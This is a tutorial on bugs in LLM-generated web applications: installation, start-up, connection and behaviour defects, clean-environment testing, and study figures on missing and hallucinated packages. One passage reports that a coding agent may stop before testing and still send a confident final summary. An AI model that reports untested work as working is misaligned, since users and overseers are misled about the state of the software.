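# Bugs in web applications written by language models, and the repairs they need

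## The parts of a web application and how a model comes to write one

A web application is a program that people use through a browser, such as an online shop, a booking system or a company's expenses form. Language models now write whole web applications, often dozens of files at once, from a description in ordinary English. Some of these applications do not install, some install but do not start, and some start and show a presentable page whose buttons do nothing. By the end, the reader should be able to get such an application running from its files, work out from the point where it stops which part needs attention, and judge how far to trust a claim that it works, whether from a model, an automatic check or a colleague who has clicked around for a minute. This takes no programming skill, but it does take some familiarity with the parts of an application and how a model produces them.

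### A room-booking application

In an application for booking an office's meeting rooms, the user picks a room, a date and an hour, types a name and presses "Book". The *front end* runs in the user's browser, where it draws the form and reacts to clicks. The *back end* runs on a server, or on the developer's computer during development. It receives requests from the front end and applies the rules, such as refusing a second booking for the same room and hour. The *database* is a separate program that stores the bookings, so that they are kept when the other parts shut down.

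Here the front end uses React, a JavaScript library for building pages, and Vite, a tool that prepares front-end code for the browser. The back end uses Express, a JavaScript library for writing servers, and the database is PostgreSQL. The project folder looks like this:

```
room-booking/
├── README.md                 how to install and start everything
├── client/                   FRONT END
│   ├── package.json          manifest: react, react-dom, vite, @vitejs/plugin-react
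│   ├── vite.config.js        passes requests under /api on to port 3000
│   ├── index.html            the page the browser loads first
│   ├── .env                  VITE_OFFICE_NAME
│   └── src/
│       ├── main.jsx          puts the React code on the page
│       └── BookingForm.jsx   the form and its "Book" button
└── server/                   BACK END
    ├── package.json          manifest: express, pg
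    ├── index.js              starts Express on port 3000
    ├── routes.js             handles /api/rooms and /api/bookings
    ├── db.js                 connects to PostgreSQL
    ├── schema.sql            creates the tables and fills in the rooms
    └── .env.example          settings to fill in: DATABASE_URL
```

Most of the code that will run is not in this folder. A *package* is a published library that a program installs and uses, and a *registry* is the public store that holds packages for download (npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python). An *import* is a line of code that loads a package or another file, such as `import express from 'express'` at the top of `index.js`. The *manifest* is the file that lists the packages a program needs (`package.json` in JavaScript, often `requirements.txt` in Python). The command `npm install` reads the manifest and downloads the packages into a folder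 called `node_modules`. npm's *About packages and modules* explains that imports find their code in that folder. Each package therefore appears in both an import and the manifest, and the language does not ensure that the two match.

A *transitive dependency* is a package that a program needs only because another package needs it. In a Python example from *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (Vangala and Malik, 2026), a manifest that lists only pandas, a library for tables of data, leads the installer to fetch five more packages that pandas relies on. The two manifests above name six packages between them, and `node_modules` will hold many more, which is normal.

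*Build time* is when a tool turns source code into the files that browsers load, and *run time* is when the program is running. An *environment variable* is a setting, such as a database address or a key, that comes from outside the code. `DATABASE_URL` holds the address, user name and password of the database, and the back end reads it at run time, each time it starts. For the front end, according to Vite's *Env Variables and Modes*, Vite copies the value of any variable whose name begins with `VITE_` into the code at build time, so a change to `VITE_OFFICE_NAME` doesn't appear until the next build. Visitors can read all front-end code, so Vite leaves out variables without that prefix, such as `DATABASE_URL`.

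A *port* is a number that identifies one of the programs listening for messages on a machine. During development, Vite's server listens on port 5173, Express on 3000 and PostgreSQL on 5432. For everyday use, the build command produces finished files that Express can send out, so the Vite server is no longer needed. A *container* is an isolated environment on a computer with its own files, tools and packages. Many developers run PostgreSQL in a container instead of installing it directly on the machine.

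### Starting it and pressing "Book"

The README of a well-made project would give commands like these:

```
# first terminal window, from room-booking/
cd server
cp .env.example .env          # then fill in DATABASE_URL
createdb rooms
psql rooms -f schema.sql
npm install
npm start

# second terminal window, from room-booking/
cd client
npm install
npm run dev
```

PostgreSQL, Express and Vite's development server are now running side by side. The browser loads `index.html` and the React code from port 5173, and the form appears. The browser and server then follow the pattern that *Client-server overview*, a page on the web developer reference site MDN, describes for any page with a database behind it. The browser sends an *HTTP request*, a message with a method (GET to fetch something, POST to create something), an address and sometimes a body of data. The server sends back a response with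 a status code, such as 200 for success or 404 for an address that does not exist.

1. The user chooses room 4, 14 December and ten o'clock, types "Ada" and presses "Book". The click runs a function in `BookingForm.jsx`.
2. The function collects the four values and sends them as an HTTP request to port 5173, where the page itself came from:

   ```
   POST /api/bookings
   Content-Type: application/json

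   {"roomId": 4, "date": "2026-12-14", "hour": 10, "name": "Ada"}
   ```

3. Vite's server receives the request. Because the address begins with `/api`, the rule in `vite.config.js` sends it on to port 3000.
4. Express looks for a function that matches both the method and the address, and finds one in `routes.js`. Had there been none, it would have replied with 404, as it does for every unlisted address in Express' *Hello world example*.
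5. That function checks that all four values are present and passes them, through `db.js`, to PostgreSQL on port 5432:

   ```
   INSERT INTO bookings (room_id, date, hour, name)
   VALUES ($1, $2, $3, $4) RETURNING id
   ```

The values travel separately from the command. The documentation of node-postgres (`pg` in the manifest) recommends this so that nothing a visitor types can run as a database command.
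6. PostgreSQL checks its rule that no room may have two bookings for the same date and hour, stores the row and returns its number, say 87.
7. Express replies with status 201, "Created", and the data `{"id": 87}`. If the hour had already been booked, PostgreSQL would have rejected the row and Express would have replied with 409, "Conflict".
8. The response returns through Vite's server to the browser. The function in `BookingForm.jsx` checks the status, and React redraws the page with a confirmation.

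The word "Booked" on the screen is weak evidence that all this took place, since step 8 could show it without steps 3 to 7. Reloading the page and finding the hour taken is much better evidence. The trace also depends on the *API contract*, an agreement between the two halves about addresses, field names, formats and permissions. No file in this project states it. It is implied only by `BookingForm.jsx` sending `roomId` and `routes.js`, in another folder, reading `roomId`.

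### Files from a chat model, files from a coding agent

A language model writes text, including code, one small piece (a token) at a time. In a plain chat, the user receives the contents of `package.json`, `db.js` and the other files as text and saves them to disk. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that without tools, the model "can only respond with text", so it writes the code without installing the packages or running the query against a database. If the model wrote `package.json` first and `db.js` a thousand lines later, the two match only if the model kept them consistent as it wrote.

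A *coding agent* is a language model that can edit files, run commands and read the results in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's agent. A program around the model sends it the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a request for an action, such as a command to run. The program carries out the action, adds the output to the text so far and queries the model again. One user request can involve hundreds of these actions. For the booking application, an agent might write the files, run `npm install`, get an error, correct the manifest, install again, start both servers and send a test booking for room 4.

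The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of taking another action, whether or not any test has passed. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* says the agent returns "something it believes works". A careful agent will have made the test booking, but a less careful one may have stopped once the server started without an error. The final message can read much the same in both cases, which is a reason to look at the commands the agent ran as well as its summary.

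A product's name is a poor guide to the kind of output it produces. A chat window with a code-running tool can work like an agent, and an agent may write a file without running it. It is more useful to know whether a person or program ran the code before delivery, and where.

### Why code that ran for the agent can fail for the user

Many agents work in a *sandbox*, a container or virtual machine (a simulated computer) separate from the user's own computer. Sandboxes come with a lot of software installed, and the user's laptop may have none of it. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* lists several versions of Node.js (the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser), Docker for running containers, and PostgreSQL 16 among the software in the virtual machine behind each cloud session. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes a container with common languages, packages and tools, and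 Google's *Environment setup* gives a similar list for its agent, Jules.

Packages are the most obvious gap. Anthropic lets users attach a setup script that installs software before the agent begins. The script belongs to the sandbox's configuration, not to the project, and a saved copy of the disk keeps the installed software available in later sessions. Suppose the script installs nodemon, a tool that restarts a server whenever its code changes, and the agent writes a start command that uses it. The command works in every session but fails with "command not found" on a laptop that never ran the script. Version differences cause similar trouble and are harder to notice. According to its *Getting Started* guide, Vite requires Node.js 20.19 or later, or 22.12 or later, so a user with version 18 can have every file in place and still be unable to start the front end.

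Settings can go missing in the same way. The sandbox's configuration may supply `DATABASE_URL` when an agent's session starts, but that value is not saved with the project. node-postgres can hide the omission, because when it finds no connection settings it tries port 5432 on the same machine, under the current user's name. If the agent has set up PostgreSQL in the sandbox with a matching user and database, the back end connects without any settings, and nobody notices that the README doesn't mention them.

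Services and their contents are even easier to leave out of the project. In Anthropic's sandbox, PostgreSQL is installed but does not run until the agent starts it with one command. The agent may then create the `bookings` table by running SQL directly. The application needs both steps, but neither changes a file in the project. Unless the agent also records them in the README and `schema.sql`, the user gets a back end with no table to write to.

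A sandbox can also lack things the user has. OpenAI makes secrets, such as keys for outside services, available only to the setup script and removes them before the agent starts work. It also turns off the agent's internet access by default. If the booking application sent confirmations through an outside e-mail service, an agent under those defaults could not send any, so that part of the code would be as untested as code written in a plain chat.

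The gap mostly closes when the agent works directly on the user's computer, as Claude Code and Codex can. It reopens when someone copies the project to a colleague's machine or a public server. Researchers deal with this by testing in a *clean environment*, a fresh machine or container with only the operating system and the language tools. Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, reset their test machines to the same 91 packages after every project, so that nothing left over from one could help the next. A user can do a simpler version of this by putting a fresh copy of the project in a new container and following the README exactly.

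### What counts as human debugging

Vangala and colleagues treat the code, the file that lists its packages, and the instructions for use as the delivery. Human debugging is then anything else a person must add, change or report back before the application works. Running the commands in the README does not count, nor does entering one's own database password where the README asks for it. Installing a package missing from the package list does count, and so does learning from an error message that `DATABASE_URL` must exist, even if the fix is quick.

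Studies can draw this boundary in different places and so report different results for the same application. Vangala and colleagues counted any debugging or added package as a failure, but they put projects that ran and still needed an outside service, such as a database, in a separate category. By that rule, the booking application might land in that category on a machine without PostgreSQL, even with no fault in its code.

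A *repair round* is one cycle of reporting a failure and changing the code or settings in response. It counts as human debugging when a person has to report the failure, so the repairs an agent makes inside its own loop do not count. In the experiment by Vangala and Malik, a program returned each error to the agent, up to a fixed number of times, and no person took part.

This matters most for *vibe coding*, building software by describing it to a model, with little or no reading of the code. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy named the practice in February 2025. His description, which Sarkar and Drosos (2025) quote in *Vibe coding*, includes copying error messages back to the model without comment, which "usually" fixes them. The programmers in the recordings that Sarkar and Drosos studied also ran the application in the browser after each change, and some used the browser's developer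 tools to find error messages or edited the code by hand. All of them had some programming experience, so the recordings don't show how a complete beginner works. But even someone who only pastes errors and never opens a file is debugging in the sense that matters here, because the application would have stayed broken without the pasted errors.

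## Sorting the defects by the step at which they appear

An error message shows where an application stopped, but the fault is often in an earlier step. If someone presses "Book" in the room-booking application and sees "Something went wrong", the cause may be that `server/package.json` leaves out a package the code imports, so the back end never started. An application has to install, start, connect its front end to its back end and then do what the user asked for, and each step depends on the ones before it. Sorting defects in that order helps in finding them as well as in counting them.

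### The four steps

Three installation defects are easy to confuse. A *missing import* occurs when the code uses a name without the line that loads it. An *undeclared package* is a real package that the code imports but the manifest does not list. A *hallucinated package* is a package name that the model made up and that is not in the public registry. A *silent defect*, which can appear at any step, leaves the application running and produces no error.

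| Step | Defect | Typical message or symptom | Does it stop the application? | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | Missing import | `express is not defined` | Yes, once the faulty line runs | Add the import line |
| Installation | Undeclared package | `Cannot find module 'pg'` | Yes, usually when the server starts | Add the package to the manifest |
| Installation | Hallucinated package | `404 Not Found` during `npm install` | Yes | Choose a real package and adapt the code to it |
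| Start-up | Packages are in place, but a setting, service, version or project file is absent or wrong | `ECONNREFUSED` on port 5432 (no database is listening) | Usually | Supply what is missing and record it in the README or `.env.example` |
| Connection | Front end and back end disagree on the API contract | 404 or 400 in the browser's developer tools; an empty list | Rarely, since both halves keep running | Change one half to match the other |
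| Behaviour | A feature is missing or does the wrong thing | A dead button; two bookings for the same room and hour | Rarely; usually silent | Describe the right behaviour, change the code, test again |

An undeclared package does not make `npm install` fail, because the command does not read the code. The error appears when Express starts and the import runs. The defect still belongs to the installation step, which finished without installing something the code needs. A missing import fits this group less well, since every package may be installed, but it is included with the other two because the repair is again a line that names a package. If the faulty line is inside a function, the error does not occur until that function runs, so a server can start normally and then fail on its first booking.

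Even the early steps have silent defects. As Vangala and colleagues point out, an undeclared package may cause no failure because it is installed anyway as a dependency of a declared package. The application works until the declared package stops using it. A forgotten `VITE_OFFICE_NAME` is a start-up defect, but the user sees only a blank where the office's name should be.

Connection defects and behaviour defects are the hardest to tell apart. A button that does nothing when clicked may have no function behind it, or it may send a request to the wrong address and ignore the reply. The network panel of the browser's developer tools usually shows which defect is present. An error in reply to the request suggests a connection defect, and no request suggests a behaviour defect. *FullStack-Agent* (2026), a study of coding agents that build whole web applications, puts both under one heading,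 "Unresponsive Component". Behaviour defects are a broad group, and Vibe Code Bench, a test of generated applications in a browser, has six categories for them.

### Tracing a failure to one cause

The following procedure gives each failure a step and counts each cause once.

1. Put a fresh copy of the project in a clean environment, run the README's commands in order and stop at the first one that fails. If none fails, load the page, carry out one complete action, such as a booking, and reload.
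2. Read the earliest error in the output of the failing step. The later ones are often consequences of it.
3. Find the smallest change that would remove the error. What that change supplies decides the step: a package means installation, a database address means start-up.
4. Make that one change and run everything again from the beginning. All the symptoms that disappear belonged to one defect.
5. Treat whatever fails next as a new defect, with a step of its own.

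Suppose the manifest omits `pg`. The server's terminal shows that Node.js cannot find it, Vite's terminal shows that nothing is answering on port 3000, the browser's developer tools show a failed request, and the form displays "Something went wrong". Adding `pg` to the manifest clears all four symptoms, so they count as one installation defect. The server may then stop again because nobody set `DATABASE_URL`, a second defect that the first had hidden.

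Five files that import the same undeclared package count as one defect. Three undeclared packages count as three, because declaring one leaves the other two undeclared. If six screens read `roomId` and the back end sends `room_id`, one change in the back end fixes all six, so they count as one connection defect. If the application fails because the user forgot to run `npm install` in `client/`, the failure does not count as a defect.

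Vangala and colleagues followed a similar loop to examine the projects that failed their test. They installed the declared packages and ran the code. If an import failed, they installed that package and ran the code again, and if they met a bug, they made the smallest fix that would get past it. Installing all the missing packages usually took two or three passes. But they listed each failed project under only one heading, so their table counts failed projects and may understate the number of defects.

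*Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) gives an indication of how often one error hides another. After a program failed, the researchers returned the test result to the model that had written it and asked for a new version. Where the original error was a missing import, the new version passed all its tests in 12.4% of cases. In another 68.0%, the import error was gone but the program still failed a test. Some of those remaining failures may be new, since the models could rewrite the whole program, but a user who fixes a missing import should still expect to find another error.

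### Working through "Cannot find module"

This message has at least four possible causes, which need different repairs, and its wording varies. Node.js prints "Cannot find module" when older code loads a package with `require`, and "Cannot find package" when newer code uses `import`. Vite prints "Failed to resolve import". The name in quotation marks is the first thing to check in each case.

A name with no dot or slash in front, such as `pg` or `express-session`, normally refers to a package. If the manifest in that half of the project lists the package, the code is probably fine and the user needs to run `npm install` in that folder. Installing `pg` in `client/` does not make it available to the server. If the manifest does not list the package, searching the npm registry shows whether it exists but was not declared, or was hallucinated. The package's page is worth reading before installation,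 because anyone can publish a package under a name that a model has invented.

An import path that begins with `./` or `../` refers to a file in the project. If the file is missing from the project, the model never wrote it, and someone has to ask for it. If the file exists, the path is wrong, sometimes only in its capitalization. `./DB.js` finds `db.js` on most Windows and Mac computers but not on a Linux server, where file names are case-sensitive. Node.js also rejects `import './db'` because it lacks the `.js` ending, although Vite accepts the same line in front-end code.

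A name such as `@/components/Button` refers to the project's own code, although it looks like a package name. In many projects `@` is a shortcut for the `src` folder, and it works only if a configuration file defines it. A missing shortcut, a missing file and a wrong path all count as start-up defects, because every package has been installed and the error is in the project itself.

Researchers divide these cases in other ways. Vangala and colleagues give "Cannot find module 'express-session'" as an example of a dependency error, a category that includes 10 of their 95 failed projects. But if an agent had merged several files into one and broken the paths between them, they classified the project under code bugs, which account for 50 of the 95. *FullStack-Agent* separates references to missing files from references to missing modules, and its module category includes both packages that do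 not exist and packages that nobody installed.

### The early classifications of functions

The published classifications began with much smaller pieces of code. Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024), in *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, studied single Python functions that three models, CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex, had written from a short description. The tasks came from real open-source projects. From 1,997 functions that failed their tests, the researchers drew 333. Two reviewers labelled each one independently, and a third settled disagreements. They arrived at ten patterns:

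| Pattern | What is wrong with the function | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | It does something other than the task | 20.77% |
| Missing Corner Case | It works except for some unusual inputs | 15.27% |
| Silly Mistake | It has, for example, two branches that do the same thing | 9.57% |
| Hallucinated Object | It uses something that nobody defined | 9.57% |
| Incomplete Generation | It is empty or breaks off | 9.57% |
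| Wrong Attribute | It asks an object for a property the object lacks | 8.55% |
| Non-Prompted Consideration | It adds an unrequested step that causes an error | 8.15% |
| Prompt-biased Code | It works only for the example in the description | 6.52% |
| Syntax Error | It breaks the grammar of the language | 6.11% |
| Wrong Input Type | It passes the wrong kind of value to a correct function | 5.91% |

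These must be percentages of the labels, not of the samples as Tambon and colleagues describe them, because they add up to 100% even though 38% of the samples had more than one label. There were about 490 labels, so roughly 30% of the 333 functions had the Misinterpretation label.

Most of the patterns would fall under behaviour in the four-step classification, and none matches an undeclared package. The models wrote one function at a time for existing projects, so they did not have to write a manifest. All three models also predate ChatGPT, so their percentages are weak evidence about coding agents in 2026.

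Missing corner cases made up 23.53% of the labels for Codex, the strongest of the three models, and 5.58% for CodeGen, while syntax errors made up 3.27% for Codex and 9.14% for CodeGen. With so few models this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that as models improve, a larger share of their bugs are silent. The 34 practitioners and researchers surveyed for the same study rated missing corner cases the hardest pattern to diagnose.

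*Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) examined 557 wrong answers by six early models to 164 short Python exercises. It labelled each error separately by root cause and by location in the code. A forgotten `import math`, for instance, is an "Import Error" by location. This avoids some of the trouble with "Cannot find module", a message that can have several causes. Most of the wrong answers compiled and ran, so even in these small exercises, error messages would have revealed only a minority of them.

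### A survey of 126 studies and a count of 86,726 errors

The November 2026 version of *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) covers 126 peer-reviewed studies published from December 2021 to June 2026. It sorts bugs into six categories (functional, stability, syntax, system, test and unspecified) with fourteen subcategories. Package and library bugs are a subcategory of functional bugs, and configuration bugs are a subcategory of system bugs. Some earlier researchers had treated hallucination as a type of bug, but the survey treats it as a possible root cause of many types. By that reasoning, a hallucinated package is a package bug caused by hallucination, and a user looking for a repair needs to know both the type and the cause.

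The survey's percentages measure how many studies reported each category of bug, not how often models produce it. Functional bugs appear in 83% of the studies, stability bugs in about 59%, syntax bugs in 48% and system bugs in fewer than 30%. Configuration bugs may be scarce in the survey because few researchers looked for them. Half of the studies used existing collections of test tasks, and the best known of these consist of short Python exercises that don't need configuration such as a database address. The GPT family appears in 85% of the studies, and Claude and Gemini each appear in fewer than 10%.

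Nogueira and colleagues counted actual errors, and many more of them than anyone before. Seven models wrote solutions to 1,651 programming-contest problems in C++, C, Java and Rust, and 86,726 of the programs failed to compile or crashed. A language model then labelled the errors. On 600 errors that people had also labelled, its labels matched theirs exactly in 81% to 91% of cases, depending on the language and on whether the program had failed to compile or had crashed. Missing imports made up 56.6% of compilation errors in C++ and 8.1% in Java. The researchers attribute the gap to C++ needing an explicit import for almost everything, even printing text, while Java loads its basic library automatically.

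For someone with a broken web application, the limits of this study matter more than its size. It excludes JavaScript and Python, in which most generated web applications are written, because errors that a compiler would catch appear there only at run time. It also excludes programs that run but give the wrong answer, so it misses most defects in the behaviour step. Every program was self-contained, and the researchers acknowledge that such tasks do not capture dependencies between files, so the study does not cover the connection step. The models were also not the strongest of their day. The most capable one tested, GPT-oss:120b, left out an import in C++ once, while an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5:14b, did so 1,331 times.

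### Why the percentages cannot be pooled

The published schemes disagree on how to classify the defect when `db.js` imports `pg` but the manifest omits it. *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026), for example, has eight structural categories, one of which covers both undeclared and hallucinated packages.

| Source | What the percentages are shares of | Where the undeclared `pg` would go |
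|---|---|---|
| Mothukuri and Parizi | Defects found without running the code | Dependency Hallucination |
| Vangala and colleagues | Failed projects | Dependency |
| *FullStack-Agent* | Failed tests, separately for front end, back end and database | Failed to Establish Connection; Form Submission Errors; possibly Tables Missing |
| Gao and colleagues | Studies that report a category | Functional bugs, under packages and libraries |
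| Nogueira and colleagues | Compilation errors, or crashes | No exact match; the nearest is an attempt to include a file that does not exist |
| Tambon and colleagues | Labels on faulty functions | No heading |

In *FullStack-Agent*, this one omission could cause several failed tests. The back end would not start, so a test of the back end would fail to connect and a test of the booking form would get an error. If the back end was supposed to create its own tables, a database test would also fail because the tables would not exist. Under the counting rule above, the omission would count as a single installation defect.

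Three of these sources give a figure for something like a missing module: 10.5% of failed projects in Vangala and colleagues, 2.7% of failed front-end tests in *FullStack-Agent*, and 56.6% of C++ compilation errors in the contest programs. An average of these figures would be meaningless because each is a share of something different.

Even within one study, a type of error's share of the total is a poor measure of how often it occurs. Missing imports made up 93.2% of the C++ compilation errors of Gemini-2.0-Flash and 53.5% of those of Qwen2.5:14b, but on the same problems the Gemini model made 532 such errors and the Qwen model made 1,331. The Gemini model's share was higher because it made few other compilation errors.

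The share of all generated applications that are affected is more useful for comparison. Vangala and colleagues reported dependency errors in 10 of 300 projects (3.3%), although many of those projects were not web applications. The error analysis in *FullStack-Agent* covered only a sample of failures, so this share cannot be calculated from its percentages.

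## Missing imports and packages at installation

An undeclared package causes no trouble on a machine that already has it installed, and the machine where an agent wrote the application often has it. To find the defect, the user has to install and run the project in a clean environment. This takes a few minutes and shows whether the problem is in the project or in one person's computer.

### The clean-environment test

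These commands test the back end of the room-booking application. They need Docker and use `node:22-slim`, a ready-made container image with a small Linux system, Node.js and npm.

```
# on the user's computer, in the folder that contains room-booking/
docker run --rm -it -v "$PWD/room-booking":/delivered:ro node:22-slim bash

# inside the container
cp -r /delivered /app
cd /app
rm -rf node_modules server/node_modules client/node_modules
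cd server
npm install
npm start
```

1. Start a fresh container. With `--rm`, Docker deletes it on exit, and `:ro` stops anything inside it from changing the original files.
2. Copy the project in and delete every `node_modules` folder, since these may hold packages from earlier installations.
3. Install only what the manifest lists. Add nothing by hand, even when a package is obviously missing.
4. Run the start command from the README.
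5. Log the first error: the command, the full message and the file it mentions. Keep the note outside the container, then leave the container.

If the project has a `package-lock.json`, the file in which npm records the exact version of every package it installed, `npm ci` is a better choice for the third step. According to npm's documentation, it removes any existing `node_modules`, never edits the manifest, and exits with an error if the manifest and the lock file don't match. `npm install` would update the lock file and continue the installation.

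The front end needs a separate test that runs `npm install` and then `npm run build` in `client/`. Vite's development server can keep running when it can't find an import, and the user may not notice until the browser requests that file. The build processes every file the page imports, so it fails if it can't find one. For a Python back end, the image could be `python:3.12-slim` and the install command `pip install -r requirements.txt`.

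An error about `DATABASE_URL` or port 5432 usually means that the installation step has passed. Node.js finds all the packages named in a program's static `import` statements before it runs any of the program's own code, so a server that fails at its database setup already has those packages.

### An undeclared `express-session`

Suppose the user asks the agent to let only staff book rooms. The agent adds a sign-in page and uses `express-session`, a package that lets the server recognise a signed-in user from one request to the next. `server/index.js` now begins with `import session from 'express-session'`, but `server/package.json` still lists only `express` and `pg`. In the agent's sandbox, signing in works. In the clean container, `npm install` finishes without complaint and `npm start` prints this:

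```
Error [ERR_MODULE_NOT_FOUND]: Cannot find package 'express-session'
imported from /app/server/index.js
```

Before installing a package, the user should check that it exists. Express's *session middleware* page gives the install command `npm install express-session`, so this one does. The user runs that command in the project's `server/` folder, outside the container. npm downloads the package and adds it to `package.json`, and a second test in a new container should get past the import.

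Running the command inside the container would also remove the error, but only there. Docker deletes the container's copy of the manifest along with the container, so the next person to install the project gets the same error.

The agent's sandbox can hide the omission in a similar way. When code in `server/` imports a package, Node.js looks in `server/node_modules` first, then in the `node_modules` folder of each parent directory. If the agent ran `npm install express-session` from `room-booking/` instead of `room-booking/server/`, npm put the package one level too high, but Node.js still found it and sign-in worked. Projects are usually shared without their `node_modules` folders, though, and the README only includes install steps for `server/` and `client/`, so a new install leaves out the package. An unexplained `package.json` at the top of the project is a sign that this has happened.

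npm also installs some undeclared packages because a declared package depends on them. Vangala and colleagues list `body-parser` among the packages that agents often forget to declare in Express projects. Express itself depends on `body-parser`, and npm normally places it where the project's own code can find it, so the undeclared import works even in a clean container. The import can fail if someone installs the project with pnpm, an alternative to npm that by default prevents project code from importing such packages. The clean-environment test therefore misses some undeclared packages that could break the application later.

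### 300 projects on clean machines

Vangala and colleagues applied this kind of test to 300 projects. They wrote 100 prompts, 40 for Python, 35 for JavaScript and 25 for Java, and gave each one to Claude Code (with Opus 4.1), Codex and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks included web scrapers, data analysis, servers and business applications with databases. In every prompt, they asked for all dependencies with their versions and told the agent to make the project "100% reproducible" in a clean environment.

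| Language | Ran as delivered | Claude Code | Gemini | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 107 of 120 (89.2%) | 32 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| JavaScript | 65 of 105 (61.9%) | 21 of 35 | 25 of 35 | 19 of 35 |
| Java | 33 of 75 (44.0%) | 20 of 25 | 7 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| All | 205 of 300 (68.3%) | 73 of 100 | 72 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

The researchers attribute the differences between languages to the manifests. A Python manifest is a plain list of names, while a Java project uses a long XML file with several kinds of dependency. JavaScript is in between, partly because `package.json` has two lists, one for packages the running program needs and another, `devDependencies`, for development tools. A package wrongly placed in `devDependencies` works on a developer's machine but is missing from a server that installs only the first list. The manifests can't fully explain the differences,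 because Claude Code got 80% of its Java projects to run, while the other two agents got about a quarter of theirs to run.

Of the 95 projects outside the 68.3%, 14 did run but needed an outside service such as a database. Counting those as successes would raise the rate to 73%. The researchers sorted all 95 by cause anyway:

| Cause | Projects | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Code bug | 50 | Correct the code |
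| Code too malformed to process | 16 | None attempted |
| Other, including packages that need conflicting versions of a third | 15 | Various |
| Missing package | 10 | Install it and add it to the manifest |
| Conflict with the system | 4 | Change the system's settings or software |

Import failures outnumber the ten missing packages because the code bugs also include the broken import paths mentioned earlier, which Vangala and colleagues did not count separately. It helps to read the error message before installing anything, since adding packages would not have made most of these projects run.

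The study's results are probably better than ordinary users would get, because few people write prompts that insist on a complete manifest. On the other hand, the agents date from 2025, and stronger ones have replaced them.

### Claimed, working and runtime packages

Vangala and colleagues describe each project's packages in three layers. The *claimed* layer contains the packages listed in the manifest. The *working* layer adds any others the researchers had to install to make the code run. The *runtime* layer adds the transitive dependencies of those packages. In one Python machine-learning project, the agent claimed three packages (scikit-learn, pandas and matplotlib). The working layer had four, because the code also imported numpy, and the runtime layer had 52.

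The gap between the claimed and working layers is the one that matters for repair. Numpy belongs in that project's manifest because the project's own code imports it. The other 48 packages do not need to be listed, since the installer fetches them automatically. A carefully written manifest would show much the same growth from 3 packages to 52, though the researchers present that growth as something the agent failed to disclose. The large runtime layer does create a different risk, because a new version of any package in it can break the application. A lock file guards against that by fixing every version.

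The paper gives two figures for how many of the 300 projects have incomplete manifests. In one place the figure is 13%, which would be 39 projects, and in the summary it is 13 projects, or 4.3%. The detailed table by agent and language also adds up to 13 projects, so 4.3% is the better figure, and the 13% looks like a count misreported as a percentage. But that table shows five Claude Code projects with a missing package, while the list of failures puts seven under that cause, so the rate can't be stated more precisely than "a few per cent".

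Most of the 13 are Python projects. Only one is in JavaScript, even though 40 of the 105 JavaScript projects did not run as delivered. All 40 of Gemini's Python projects ran, but four left out a package that the code imported. Either these four have the silent defect described above for `body-parser`, or the missing package was optional.

The paper also gives conflicting figures for how much the package count grows between the claimed and runtime layers. A chart shows no growth for JavaScript projects (a multiplier of 1.0), but an equation a few lines later gives 9.7. For Python the two figures are 2.5 and 12.3, and for Java 9.5 and 18.4. The researchers suspect that their JavaScript analysis for the chart captured only direct dependencies. They are probably right, because the later 1,000-run study by Vangala and Malik, which used a fresh container for each project, found a JavaScript average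 of 11.4.

Comparing the languages would be a mistake in any case, because the researchers counted packages differently. For Python, they recorded the packages that the running program loaded. For JavaScript and Java, they used the installer's list, which includes packages the program may never use.

### Imports from libraries that change quickly

The rate of a few per cent in the 300-project study is mostly for common, stable packages. Imports go wrong far more often when a library's structure keeps changing. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) studied Python programs built on LangChain, AutoGen and CrewAI, frameworks for writing AI agents. They turned 100 GitHub projects into written task descriptions and had language models, including Mistral and DeepSeek, write the code. Two people then checked each file's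 imports against the libraries' documentation. They found 228 errors in 84 of the 100 files.

| Error | Number | Share | Files | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect import path | 93 | 40.8% | 81 | Loading `ChatOpenAI` from `langchain.chat_models` when it is in `langchain_openai` |
| Missing import | 79 | 34.6% | 54 | Using AutoGen's components without `import autogen` |
| Hallucinated import | 28 | 12.3% | 25 | Loading `OpenAIGym`, which does not exist, from the real package `openai` |
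| Deprecated import | 17 | 7.5% | 17 | Using the old form of the `openai` library |
| Unused import | 11 | 4.8% | 9 | Importing `requests` and never using it |

A missing import needs one more line of code, and the manifest may already be right. An incorrect import path can need changes to both the code and the manifest. For example, `ChatOpenAI` moved into a separate package, `langchain-openai`, so correcting the import without adding that package to the manifest only replaces one error with another. Python runs unused imports too, so the program stops if the package is not installed. The quickest fix is to delete the unused import.

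These models tended to choose the right library but had outdated information about its contents. Majdoub and colleagues give an example from a newer model, GPT-5.2. They asked it for a LangChain program that answers questions about a PDF file. It wrote about 60 lines, and three of its import statements did not match the current version of the library.

The choice of libraries is one of several reasons why errors appeared in 84% of files but missing packages in about 4% of projects. Majdoub and colleagues counted every faulty import a reader could find, whether or not it would stop the program, in code that models wrote without running it. Vangala and colleagues counted missing packages in the output of coding agents. Majdoub and colleagues also warn that their results may not carry over to stable libraries or to other languages, including JavaScript. React and Express change more slowly than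 LangChain, so most booking applications should do better.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave five models another 300 tasks. Without help, GPT-5 made 168 errors and Llama 3 made 339. GPT-5's mix of errors differed from the first experiment. Its largest group was deprecated libraries, with 49 errors, while missing imports accounted for 29. The researchers then built a system that fetched the libraries' current documentation, had the model write the code from it, and checked the result. With this system, GPT-5's errors fell to 104 and Llama 3's to 176.

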